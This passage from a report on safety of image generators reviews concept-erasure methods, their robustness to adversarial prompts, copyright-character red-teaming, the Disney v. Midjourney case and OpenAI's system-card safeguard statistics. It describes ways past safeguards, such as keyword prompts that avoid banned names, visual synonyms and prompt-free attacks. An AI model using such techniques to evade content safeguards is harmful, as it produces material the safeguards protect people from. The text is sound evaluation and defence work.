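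The one of them that needs the least compute again changes only the text encoder. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 50 prompts that describe nudity and, for each, five harmless prompts with a similar scene or subject. A small network, the discriminator, learns to tell from the encoder's output whether the prompt described nudity. The encoder learns to produce output that the discriminator can't tell apart, while a penalty keeps its output for harmless prompts close to the original.

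The reasoning is that if the two kinds of prompt look the same after encoding, the denoising network has no way to treat them differently. Farashah and colleagues express this as a bound:

risk on nudity prompts ≤ risk on harmless prompts + D

Here the risk is the probability that the picture shows nudity. D is the largest difference any classifier can achieve between the share of nudity prompts it flags and the share of harmless prompts it flags. For example, if the best classifier flags 12% of the encoded nudity prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, D is 0.07. If harmless prompts produce nudity 1% of the time, nudity prompts can then do so at most 8% of the time. The bound applies on average to prompts like those in the two groups. An attacker can choose a very different prompt, so the method still needs testing against attacks.

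On Stable Diffusion 1.4, three collections of adversarial prompts succeeded on average 1.14% of the time against TEA, 1.38% against AdvUnlearn and 32.62% against ESD. The difference between TEA and AdvUnlearn is negligible, but in the same comparison TEA trained in about five seconds and AdvUnlearn in about 15 hours. TEA has to change the encoder's output for the whole prompt. When Farashah and colleagues applied the discriminator only to the words that express nudity, the attacks' success rate on one of the three collections rose from 1.2% to 28.3%, because the encoder spreads a word's meaning into its output for other words.

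TEA also works on newer models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has three text encoders and uses flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction from noise towards a picture instead of the noise itself. TEA cut average attack success on this model from 42.79% to 7.49%. Two of the retrained encoders also fit FLUX.1-dev, a model from another company, and cut its rate from 66.24% to 24.51% with no further training. Many of the remaining successes on FLUX appear to be false alarms by NudeNet on clothed people. When measured with LlavaGuard, a model that classifies pictures as safe or unsafe, the remaining rates were 0.3%, 0.83% and 16.46% on the three collections.

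Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, argue that changing the response to text leaves the model's ability to draw the concept in place. They therefore retrain the denoising network with pairs of pictures. For nudity they used 109 pictures and an edited copy of each in which an image editor had added clothes. The program adds noise to the original picture and trains the network to predict whatever noise would lead to the clothed copy:

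target = (x_t − √ā_t · x_clothed) / √(1 − ā_t)

This is the noise formula from the start of the report, solved for the noise, with the clothed picture replacing the original. Suppose √ā_t is 0.8 and √(1 − ā_t) is 0.6. Suppose also that one value is 1 in the original picture and 0.5 in the clothed copy. If the added noise is 0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. The target is (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6, or about 1.17. Removing that much noise gives 0.5, the value in the clothed copy.

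VisualErase trains the network on this target both with the picture's description as a prompt and with no prompt. The training without a prompt proved essential in a test on Van Gogh's style. An attack that uses no text recovered the style in 66% of cases when Xiang and colleagues trained only with prompts, compared with 2% when they trained only without prompts. They ran all their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is more than four years old, so it is unclear how well the method would work on current models.

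Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, blame incomplete erasure on the half-finished pictures used in training. If these come from the original model, the edited model may soon produce half-finished pictures unlike any it was trained on, and the erasure may not work on them. OPSD-Erase therefore generates pictures with the current edited model and corrects it at every step:

loss at one step = ½ ‖next_edited(x_t, unsafe prompt) − next_original(x_t, safe prompt)‖²

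Here "next" is the half-finished picture that a model produces from x_t. The safe prompt replaces the forbidden subject with a harmless one. For unrelated prompts, training keeps the edited model's steps close to the original model's.

To support this explanation, Zheng and colleagues measured the same difference along the path from noise to picture. It stayed small for OPSD-Erase and was much larger for Concept Ablation, UCE and another method, SPM. This supports the explanation only moderately, because OPSD-Erase was trained to minimise that difference. The comparison also left out ESD, which already trains on half-finished pictures from the copy it is editing.

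Even so, the results on adversarial prompts are strong. The table gives the percentage of pictures NudeNet flagged. All the collections except I2P consist of adversarial prompts.

| Prompts | AdvUnlearn on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | OPSD-Erase on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Original Z-Image | OPSD-Erase on Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 1.71 | 0.54 | 10.63 | 1.07 |
| MMA | 0.30 | 0.60 | 42.30 | 0.00 |
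| P4D | 1.99 | 1.99 | 46.36 | 0.00 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 6.33 | 0.00 | 41.77 | 1.27 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 3.52 | 0.00 | 17.61 | 2.81 |

Zheng and colleagues also erased all seven I2P categories together, including violence and self-harm. Measured with a different automatic judge, the share of unsafe pictures from violent prompts fell from 40.1% to 5.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 11.8% to 3.3% on Z-Image, a flow-matching model from 2025. OPSD-Erase takes more computation to train than simpler methods because it has to keep generating new pictures, and it needs a sensible, harmless substitute for every erased concept.

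### Does robustness carry over to new attacks?

AdvUnlearn's protection carries over to other text-based attacks. An attack that uses the same measure of success as the training search succeeded 19.72% of the time, close to UnlearnDiffAtk's 21.13%. Two attacks that search for a prompt to match a given image succeeded 3.52% and 5.63% of the time.

The results are different for attacks that don't rely on words. Xiang and colleagues tested several methods with learned embeddings and with TINA+, their own inverted-image attack, which uses starting noise instead of text. The table gives success rates for nudity in percent, according to NudeNet and to a stricter judge that counts only clearly recognisable explicit anatomy.

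| Attack | Judge | Original | ESD | AdvUnlearn | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | NudeNet | 100.0 | 76.1 | 23.2 | 30.5 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Stricter | 39.8 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Learned embedding | NudeNet | 32.4 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 0.0 |
| Learned embedding | Stricter | 3.5 | 46.5 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| TINA+ | NudeNet | 100.0 | 86.4 | 92.4 | 19.5 |
| TINA+ | Stricter | 42.4 | 39.0 | 44.9 | 0.0 |

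AdvUnlearn did about as badly as the unprotected model against TINA+. This is expected because the attack uses no prompt and AdvUnlearn left the denoising network unchanged. TEA also leaves that network unchanged, so the same attack would probably succeed against TEA. But TINA+, like other tests with inverted images, may overstate how badly erasure failed.

The rates for learned embeddings are harder to interpret. The original model scored far lower than ESD and AdvUnlearn, though it readily generates nudity when prompted. Perhaps the embeddings learned for the erased models were stronger. These rates show that the attack can bypass AdvUnlearn, but they are a poor basis for ranking the models.

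VisualErase resisted attacks it had not trained on, which is good evidence for changing the denoising network, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the images are judged. By NudeNet's count, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded more often against VisualErase than against AdvUnlearn. Xiang and colleagues give examples of NudeNet flagging male torsos, armour and puppets, so its rates are clearly too high. Their own stricter judge gives rates that are too low. On the 83 labelled pictures they used to set its thresholds, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 explicit ones, and it counts a heavily blurred body as a successful erasure.

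The way an erasure method is tested can affect its measured robustness more than the choice of method does. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against AdvUnlearn is 21.13% in the original paper, 23.2% or 0.7% in Xiang and colleagues' tests, depending on the judge, and 3.52% in Zheng and colleagues' tests. The last figure comes from a collection of adversarial prompts, apparently prepared in advance, whereas the original paper's test involved searching for new text against the edited model. Prepared prompts are easier to withstand, so OPSD-Erase's 0% on the same collection doesn't show that it would withstand a new search. Zheng and colleagues list attacks that adapt to the defence as future work.

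They did test whether erasure survives rewording, using a harmless example. They trained Z-Image to draw dogs instead of cats, then tried 200 prompts that differed from the training prompts in vocabulary and structure, half of them in Chinese. Cats appeared in 0.5% of the pictures, compared with 52% for a version of ESD adapted to the same model. Because OPSD-Erase was trained only on English prompts, this is convincing evidence that its erasure survives ordinary rewording.

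Neither TEA nor OPSD-Erase is claimed to withstand someone who trains the model further. Farashah and colleagues leave such attacks to future work, and Zheng and colleagues exclude them.

### What harmless content is lost

Four papers report that AdvUnlearn makes the model follow prompts less accurately. Its CLIP score was about 7% below the original model's in its own paper and in tests by Farashah and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, and about 9% below in tests by Xiang and colleagues. On the same model, TEA lost about 2%, OPSD-Erase less than 1% and VisualErase nothing measurable. The newer methods therefore seem to have improved the trade-off between robustness and image quality, at least for ordinary captions.

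The trade-off remains on newer models. TEA lowered the CLIP score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 32.25 to 31.13, a larger drop than two weaker methods caused. On Z-Image, Zheng and colleagues used GenEval, which checks whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. OPSD-Erase lowered the GenEval score from 61.21 to 59.05 when it erased only sexual content, and to 55.23 when it erased all seven I2P categories. In the broader test, the adapted ESD left fewer unsafe pictures than OPSD-Erase (1.3% compared with 4.1%) but lowered the GenEval score to 14.48.

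Erasing one person can also remove people in general. When Farashah and colleagues used AdvUnlearn to erase a celebrity, only 70.8% of pictures from prompts naming that celebrity contained a detectable face. A test that only checks whether the celebrity is recognisable would count the faceless pictures as successes. With TEA, at least 96.8% contained a face. After TEA had erased ten celebrities, a classifier recognised 82.6% of the pictures of 100 other celebrities, compared with 89.8% for the original model.

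Erasing a concept can badly damage closely related ones even when average scores barely change. Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased one dog breed, the Chesapeake Bay retriever, and checked whether the model could still draw other breeds. ESD-u kept only 41.94% of the original model's accuracy on those breeds, although its CLIP score fell by less than 4%. UCE kept 49.12%. Their own method, which identifies related concepts in advance and protects them, kept 79.13%, but the erased breed was still recognisable in 16% of its pictures.

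The usual tests barely measure how erasure affects images close to nudity, such as swimwear, classical sculpture and medical illustration. Zhang and colleagues filtered out prompts that focused on particular body parts or attractive clothing, so the penalty did not directly protect such pictures. Zheng and colleagues excluded prompts containing the erased concept from their quality tests. That is reasonable when the aim is to erase all nudity, but a developer who wants to block only sexual pictures would need to test harmless nudity separately.

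## Copyrighted characters and artists' styles

A tester can usually recognise nudity from the picture alone, but whether a picture infringes copyright depends on which earlier work it resembles, how closely, what the user will do with it, and in which country. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that courts in many countries ask whether two characters are "substantially similar", and treat a character as a combination of distinctive features. For example, the copyright on the earliest Mickey Mouse has expired, but copyright can still protect distinctive features that Disney added in later versions, so a costume detail could decide whether a picture infringes.

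Whether an image infringes copyright depends partly on how it is used, because American law allows some unlicensed copying, called fair use, for purposes such as criticism and parody. The law also varies by country. Japan lets AI companies train on copyrighted works within certain limits, and a Chinese court has held an image service liable for pictures resembling the superhero Ultraman.

Copyright protects particular works and often the characters in them, but generally not an artist's style. Anyone may paint a new scene in a living artist's style, as long as they don't copy an actual painting.

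No red team can settle these legal questions, so testers usually ask a simpler one: would someone recognise the character?

### Probing Midjourney and DALL·E 3 by hand

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, and Reid Southen, an artist who has worked on films for several Hollywood studios, published *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024. Southen made all the pictures with an ordinary Midjourney subscription, typing the prompts by hand.

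He began with prompts that named a film, and an early release of Midjourney's version 6 returned images almost identical to shots from that film. To test whether a user could infringe by accident, the pair then tried prompts that named no film or character. They still got recognisable figures from *Star Wars* and video games, as well as close copies of whole film frames, in one case from a single everyday word. In two weeks they found hundreds of recognisable characters. OpenAI's DALL·E 3, which they used through Microsoft's Bing, also drew well-known characters that the prompts had not named.

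Marcus and Southen call such results "existence proofs", meaning they show that something can happen but not how often. The two don't report how many prompts failed, so the success rate is unknown. Their method also favours famous works, because a tester has to recognise the original. They quote a social media user who pointed out that everyone knows Mario, but nobody would recognise an obscure wildlife photograph if a model reproduced it. A reader commented on the article that models memorise images that appear many times in the training data, so a photograph that appears once should be fairly safe. That is plausible, but this kind of test can't check it.

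Other people got similar results within two days. Marcus notes that one was a journalist at Tom's Hardware. Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, then banned three more accounts he opened to continue. It also added to its terms of service that users who try to violate intellectual property rights may face legal action or a permanent ban, with no exception for people testing the system. One user's prompt to OpenAI's system first produced the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO and was later refused, so OpenAI may have been fixing individual cases as they came up.

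Marcus and Southen favour training only on licensed work as the remedy. They expected filters to be too lax in some cases and too strict in others, and they cite a request for a toilet in a desert that Bing refused as unsafe.

### Measuring how often it happens

Luxi He and colleagues tested the same idea on a fixed list of 50 characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Batman, Pikachu and Elsa. They ran most of their tests on Playground v2.5, a downloadable model, and repeated the main ones on three other image models and a video model. The model generated one picture for each character. They then used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, to check whether the picture showed a copyrighted character and, if so, which one. They ran each test three times and averaged the counts.

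To find prompts that leave out a character's name, the researchers had GPT-4 write lists of keywords and descriptions of about 60 words. They then ranked the keywords in several ways. The most effective was by how often each word appeared with the character's name in the captions of LAION, a huge public collection of web images. Many image models learn from such captions, so a word that often appears with a character's name can lead a model to draw that character.

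They also tested, as a simple defence, putting the character's name in the negative prompt, which describes what the image should not contain.

| Prompt | Characters drawn, out of 50 | With the name as a negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Character's name | 30.3 | 23.7 |
| Name, after automatic rewriting | 14.3 | 7.7 |
| Description of about 60 words | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| 5 keywords from LAION captions | 19.7 | 12.3 |
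| 20 selected keywords | 28.0 | 20.7 |
| 50 selected keywords | 29.7 | 16.0 |

Five keywords worked nearly as well as a full description, and 20 worked nearly as well as the name. A banned-word list containing all 50 characters' names would have stopped none of these prompts. Misspelling the names, the usual way around such a list, worked much less well. The model drew only 8 of the 50 characters from names with one letter changed, and one from names with three letters changed.

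DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named a character, but some prompts that described a character without naming it produced close likenesses. He et al. give examples but no rate.

### Rewriting and negative prompts

OpenAI used automatic rewriting as a safeguard with DALL·E. A language model replaces the user's request with a longer prompt meant to describe a different, more generic character. He and colleagues imitated this with GPT-4 and instructions that other people had extracted from OpenAI's system, which may not match the real ones exactly. Rewriting cut the number of characters drawn by about half, from 30.3 to 14.3. When it failed, the new prompt tended to contain more of the telltale keywords, as the language model had sometimes described the original character instead of a substitute.

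The best defence, which combined rewriting with a negative prompt containing the character's name and ten keywords, cut the count to 4.3. On the other three image models, it cut the count from between 25 and 34 characters to about 2 to 5. It was less effective on the video model, where the count fell from 28.3 to 11.3.

A defence could get a low count by making the model draw something irrelevant, so the researchers also measured whether the picture kept the general subject, such as a cartoon mouse for Mickey. On a scale from 0 to 1, Playground scored 0.75 without any defence and 0.81 with the best combination. Prompts with badly misspelled names scored 0.33. The best combination would therefore still satisfy users who wanted a cartoon mouse, but not those who wanted Mickey himself.

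The figure of 4.3 applies only to requests that originally named the character, which are the easiest to identify. For requests that only described the character, the researchers tested the name as a negative prompt without rewriting the request, which left 10.3 characters.

The combined defence also depends on knowing which character to exclude. He and colleagues assumed that the developer knew this, then separately tested whether a language model could detect prompts that refer to a character. It detected 93.7% of them and wrongly flagged 3.3% of ordinary prompts. If 100 of 10,000 prompts referred to a character, it would detect about 94 and wrongly flag about 330. That many false alarms would be a serious problem for a filter that refuses requests, but they do little harm here because the user still gets a picture, only without a character they had not asked for.

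Later evidence supports the finding that a model can draw a character that the prompt doesn't name. Disney and Universal got a similar result from Midjourney for the lawsuit described below. The evidence for the defences is weaker, because He and colleagues tested them on models from 2023 and 2024, with prompts that weren't adapted to get past them. The AI agents that Xue and colleagues built in 2026 do adapt their prompts, and they recovered two copyrighted characters from models from which they had been erased, which other automated methods seldom managed. A persistent user would probably also get past prompt rewriting and negative prompts more often than the original figures suggest.

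### Recognition is not infringement

Six of the researchers labelled 200 pictures to check GPT-4V's verdicts, and the model agreed with their majority view 82.5% of the time. At that rate, it would get about nine of every 50 pictures wrong, so a difference of one character between two defences means very little, but a fall from 30 to 4 is far too large to come from such errors. GPT-4V's accuracy fell to 69% when the question named the character to look for, perhaps because the name acted as a hint.

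Even a perfect judge would measure only whether a character is recognizable, and a court considers more than that. The list of 50 includes Cinderella and Snow White, who come from old fairy tales. Anyone may draw the fairy-tale heroines, but not Disney's versions of them, and a judge that only identifies the character may not distinguish the two.

More recent work on erasure hasn't closed this gap. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) lists the most widely used measures as the success rate of erasure, FID and the CLIP score. FID measures how realistic pictures look as a group, and the CLIP score measures how well they match their prompts. Xue and colleagues ask a model that can process images whether an erased character is present, which is again a yes-or-no test of recognition. None of these measures compares a picture feature by feature with a particular protected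 work, as a court would.

### The studios' case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in federal court in California on 11 June 2025. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) places pictures from Midjourney beside pictures of the studios' characters. Most of the prompts named the character or film, but one asked only for a generic action scene and produced Spider-Man. The complaint also reproduces a series of Marcus and Southen's images, most of them from prompts that named no character or film.

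The studios cite these pictures as evidence that Midjourney copied their films to train its models, and argue that the pictures are themselves unauthorised copies. A single example is more useful in a copyright case than in a safety evaluation, because a copyright owner can sue over particular copies, however rare they are, while a safety team needs to know how often a filter fails.

In their complaint, the studios also point out that Midjourney already blocks some violence and nudity. They argue that it could block their characters in the same way, by rejecting prompts or screening finished images. They say other image services do this, and that Midjourney ignored their requests to do so before they sued.

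Midjourney replied in the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document that both sides filed that October. It argues that training on publicly available images is fair use, because the model learns general concepts from billions of pictures and uses those concepts to make new ones. It also argues that users, not the company, create the images. It says that the vast majority of the more than a billion pictures generated so far have nothing to do with the studios' works, and that many of the rest are commentary or non-commercial fan art. It adds that the studios never used its procedure for reporting specific images, and that many of their own employees use Midjourney.

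How often characters appear therefore matters to Midjourney's defence, even if it matters less to the studios' claim. Neither side's figures show how often this happens, because the studios chose their examples and Midjourney gives no count of pictures that contain the characters.

Prompts that name no character are relevant to who made the copy. If a user types "Shrek", Midjourney can plausibly argue that the user chose to copy Shrek. That argument is much harder to make when a user asks for a generic scene and gets Spider-Man. Images from such prompts are therefore probably more useful to the studios as evidence than more images of characters requested by name.

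The studios also state in the joint report that after Midjourney launched a video feature, it refused to animate some images of their characters, but lifted the block about two months later. If that is correct, the company was able to block some characters, though it is unclear how reliably.

Warner Bros. brought a similar suit in September 2025, and the court combined the two cases. The judge set a deadline of 19 August 2026 for private mediation, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt order for Disney v. Midjourney to private mediation* (2025). The case continued after that date, so mediation had evidently not settled it.

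Much of the dispute in 2026 has been about evidence. *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* (Atkins, 2026) reported that a magistrate judge ordered the studios in June to hand over some data on their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests. In July, Midjourney was still pressing for details of the studios' internal use of AI, according to *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026).

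On 29 September, the same magistrate judge approved a more important exchange, described in PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Midjourney must copy all the image and video data used to train versions 4 to 8 and its video model, including captions, into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The studios' experts will be able to search the data for the films directly, and perhaps count how often each character's name appears in the captions, whereas red teams could only infer from the outputs what Midjourney had trained on.

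Midjourney has also asked the court to reject the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for what their customers copy. The studios answer that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-October, according to PayAuthors, and the sides were still exchanging evidence on the rest of the case.

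### Erasure as a remedy

A developer could try to erase a character from the model instead of filtering requests for it, but this would address only part of the studios' complaint. Xie and colleagues distinguish concept erasure, which suppresses what a model can draw, from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training images. Erasing Shrek would reduce new pictures of Shrek, but it would not undo any copying during training.

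Erasure has had some of its best results with artists' styles. AdvUnlearn, which trains the erased model against attacks, cut the success rate of a text-based attack on Van Gogh's style from 36% to 2%. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on characters such as Mario or Elsa.

Characters are probably harder to erase because most erasure methods start from a name, and He and colleagues found that 20 ordinary words can produce a character nearly as well as its name can. A developer could erase the descriptions as well, but each part of a description also appears in many harmless pictures, so the model would lose ordinary hats, hairstyles and occupations.

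AdvUnlearn might deal with some of these descriptions, because it trains on inputs whose embeddings lie close to that of the concept's name. He and colleagues wrote 100 descriptions of each character and compared their embeddings with that of the character's name. The description closest to the name produced the character for 24 of the 50 characters, which suggests that training around the name would help. But the most distant description produced the character for 16, and the training might not cover descriptions that far from the name.

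Styles are also harder to erase than the comparison with Van Gogh suggests. The agents built by Xue and colleagues brought his style back in 90% of images after ESD had erased it from the model. Prompts can describe a style indirectly too, through its period, colours and brushwork. Characters are a harder legal problem because one close likeness may be enough for a lawsuit, while a picture that only resembles a Van Gogh infringes no copyright.

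Erasure also can't closely match what the law protects. A model that has lost the name "Mickey Mouse" will probably have lost both the early version, which anyone may now draw, and the later ones that are still protected. It will be as unable to produce the character for a parodist or critic as for a seller of counterfeit toys. A hosted service could at least make exceptions, or restore the character if the studio granted a licence.

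### Should a generator refuse to imitate a style?

Copyright seldom protects a style, so a company that blocks one is usually going further than the law requires. OpenAI did this with DALL·E, according to the extracted instructions that He and colleagues reprint. It told the language model not to name any artist or studio whose latest work dates from after 1912, and to substitute three adjectives, an artistic movement or period, and the artist's main medium. This ruled out Picasso and Kahlo but allowed Goya and Van Gogh, although Van Gogh's style is the usual test case for erasure.

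The case for blocking is that a generator can imitate a living artist thousands of times a day, for customers who might otherwise have hired that artist. Copyright law developed with human imitators in mind, who need years of practice and work slowly. He and colleagues acknowledge that artists could lose income even if courts find that training is lawful and no output copies a protected work. Individual artists seldom have the lawyers that Disney has, so a company's own rule may be the only protection they get.

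But artists have always learned by imitating one another, and the law leaves styles unprotected partly to preserve that freedom. A satirist, a student comparing painters, and an illustrator working in the manner of old comic books all have lawful reasons to ask for a style. The 1912 cut-off also blocks the styles of artists who died decades ago and can no longer lose commissions. Erasing a style can restrict even more than the developer intended. When Gandikota and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, they also weakened other artists' styles.

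Refusing prompts that name living artists seems the most defensible compromise. It stops customers from requesting an imitation by name, but leaves the general style open to anyone who can describe it. It may not protect artists much, since a customer can get fairly close to a style with a few well-chosen adjectives. Erasing a style from a downloadable model is harder to justify, because it takes the style away from every user, including those with a lawful purpose.

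Neither measure pays artists for the use of their work in training, which is what Marcus and Southen most want to change. A group of artists sued Stability AI and other companies in 2023, and the courts have been slow to decide the case. The *Andersen v. Stability AI Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) shows that in January 2026 the artists were seeking permission to file a third amended complaint, and the motions that could decide the case before trial were still to come.

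## OpenAI's image models: tests before release and by outsiders afterwards

OpenAI places many restrictions on its image models, including a rule against imitating living artists. Its system cards, documents that accompany new models, describe how it tested them, which risks it looked for and which safeguards it added. In 2024 and 2026, people outside OpenAI found that products built on these tested models still produced sexual and violent images.

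### DALL·E 2: early users as testers

OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to a limited number of trusted users in April 2022. A press report in the AI Incident Database welcomed this as more cautious than the release of GPT-3, an earlier language model that some companies were already using commercially while scholars were still looking for biases in it.

OpenAI's rules for DALL·E 2 prohibited violent, adult and political images, among others. The company filtered prompts and uploaded pictures, and used people and software to watch for misuse. By 18 May, early users had made more than 3 million images and OpenAI had improved its text filters, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). It then began admitting up to 1,000 more people a week. Early users run into faults that a professional tester might not think of, but users chosen because the company trusts them are unlikely to try as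 hard as an attacker would to get around the safeguards.

### DALL·E 3: named testers and a better image check

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) names 16 outside testers. They looked for sexual content, misinformation, bias and help with weapons, using both ChatGPT and the API, the programmers' interface to the model. OpenAI also studied more than 100,000 requests from a trial of an early version.

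Adversarial testers could get forbidden pictures from the early version by using "visual synonyms", harmless words for something that looks like the forbidden thing. OpenAI took this as evidence that text filters were not enough and combined several safeguards. ChatGPT could refuse a request, and classifiers and lists of banned words checked the text. ChatGPT also rewrote prompts, replacing public figures and brands with general descriptions. A classifier then checked the finished picture for "racy" content, meaning nudity or sexual content.

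The first version of that classifier performed poorly because OpenAI had labelled its training pictures according to the prompts that produced them. A forbidden prompt often produces a harmless picture, so many labels were wrong. OpenAI examined 1,024 pictures by hand to choose a cut-off for an image checker from Microsoft, then used the checker to correct the labels.

Pictures with only a small explicit area were a second problem, as they had been for the Stable Diffusion safety checker. OpenAI made training examples by pasting racy pictures onto harmless ones, covering a fifth of their area. It also pasted harmless pictures onto other harmless ones so that the classifier could not just learn to spot a pasted rectangle. In use, the classifier examined three sections of each picture and kept the highest score.

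The share caught rose from 1.6% to 78.1% on 64 difficult pictures, many with small explicit areas, and from 73.5% to 93.9% on pictures from the trial. False alarms on a separate test set fell from 22.3% to 10.4% over the same series of changes. Both kinds of error fell, so the gain did not come merely from moving the threshold. A false-alarm rate of 10.4% would still be a nuisance if it applied to ordinary pictures, but OpenAI doesn't describe the test set well enough to tell whether it does.

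If the classifier flagged a picture, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to steer the denoising process away from racy images. OpenAI added this step because harmless prompts occasionally produced sexualised pictures, especially of women. On a set of such prompts, the launch version produced sexualised pictures 0.7% of the time. The card gives no earlier rate for comparison.

OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent training images because they had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, and it added narrower filters for the most explicit material. Stability AI had run into a similar problem with Stable Diffusion 2.0.

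For public figures, the trial showed that the model sometimes drew them without being asked by name. OpenAI added refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a check on the finished picture. It then tried 500 requests written by GPT-4. Public figures had appeared in 2.5% of the early version's pictures, and none appeared in the launch version's. (No failures in 500 tries is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 0.6%.)

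A second test used 500 requests from the trial that were likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% produced one, while ChatGPT refused 33.8% and the image system refused another 29.0%. These requests asked for public figures less openly than the synthetic ones, so some of the refusals probably went to people who had not wanted a public figure, though OpenAI did not report how many.

OpenAI responded to artists' complaints by refusing requests for images in the style of a living artist and keeping a list of names to block.

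### GPT-4o: two rates that pull against each other

In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into GPT-4o, which does not use diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three layers:

1. The chat model reads the request and may refuse to start the image generator.
2. If it does start it, classifiers check the text and any uploaded pictures, and can block the request before the generator draws anything.
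3. Once the picture exists, more classifiers and a model trained to reason about OpenAI's rules decide whether the user may see it.

The outside testers came from OpenAI's network of red teamers and from Scale AI, a company that supplies human testers and data. OpenAI turned their conversations into one test set, used a program to write a second, and built a third from text prompts meant to reflect real use. An automatic grader scored the results, at least those for the separate categories of harm. The table gives percentages for the second and third layers alone ("blocking") and for those layers combined with the chat model's refusals.

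| Test set | No unsafe output, blocking only | No unsafe output, all layers | No wrongful refusal, blocking only | No wrongful refusal, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | 95.5 | 97.1 | 94.1 | 85.6 |
| Automated red teaming | 96.9 | 97.5 | 89.9 | 83.0 |
| Realistic prompts | 92.9 | 93.2 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Human red teaming, erotic (364 examples) | 97.1 | 97.9 | 91.2 | 88.4 |
| Human red teaming, violent, abusive or hateful (1,266 examples) | 91.4 | 95.2 | 91.7 | 79.5 |

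In tests on the human red teamers' conversations, adding the chat model's refusals as an extra layer cut unsafe output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%.

Whether the extra layer is worth having depends on how many requests are harmful. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests break the rules, and that the rates from human red teaming apply to harmful and harmless requests alike. The layer would then prevent one or two unsafe pictures and wrongly refuse about 840 more harmless requests. Red teamers write borderline requests, so this overstates the number of wrong refusals. With the rates for realistic prompts, the layer would wrongly refuse about 30 more harmless requests per 10,000, but would prevent only about one unsafe picture per 30,000. A developer might reasonably accept either trade-off to stop a sexual deepfake of a real person, but not to stop a slightly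 too bloody film poster.

The system did worse on violence than on erotic content by both measures. With all layers active, it produced unsafe output in 4.8% of the violent, abusive or hateful examples and wrongly refused 20.5%. OpenAI's rules help explain this, because they generally allow violence in art and fiction but not photorealistic gore in certain contexts, so the system has to judge a picture's purpose as well as its content.

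Oddly, the realistic prompts led to unsafe output more often than the red teamers' attacks did. OpenAI doesn't explain why, though the mix of harms may differ between the sets. It also doesn't publish how many requests in each set broke its rules. If the first rate is a share of all requests and many of them were harmless, the score would be good even if the safeguards were weak.

Some over-blocking was deliberate. At launch, OpenAI did not let users edit photographs of children, and used a classifier to recognise them. In a test of nearly 4,000 pictures, the classifier caught 97% of photorealistic children, but 20% of the pictures it flagged were not of photorealistic children. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit their own photographs.

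Other rules became more permissive. The generator could now draw adult public figures unless they opted out, though not in erotic or otherwise prohibited pictures. OpenAI argued that this would allow satire and educational uses. The company continued to refuse requests for the styles of living artists but allowed those of studios, and users soon posted large numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli. ChatGPT sometimes refused these requests, citing copyright. The Decoder noted that OpenAI apparently did not intend this.

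### The 2026 cards

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) covers the product built on GPT-Image-2. It is more informative about the layers of safeguards than the earlier cards because OpenAI let the model generate images from hostile prompts, then checked which safeguards would have caught the unsafe ones. An automatic grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. In "thinking" mode, the system reasons about the request before generating an image.

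| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Of these, caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Of these, missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
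| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

OpenAI's headline figure is that 99.1% of pictures in standard mode were either harmless or caught by its checks. The checks missed the other 27, which were 3.9% of the pictures that broke the rules. This second percentage is the better measure of the checks themselves. In thinking mode the checks missed a larger share of the rule-breaking pictures, but there were fewer to catch because the model had turned many forbidden requests into harmless pictures.

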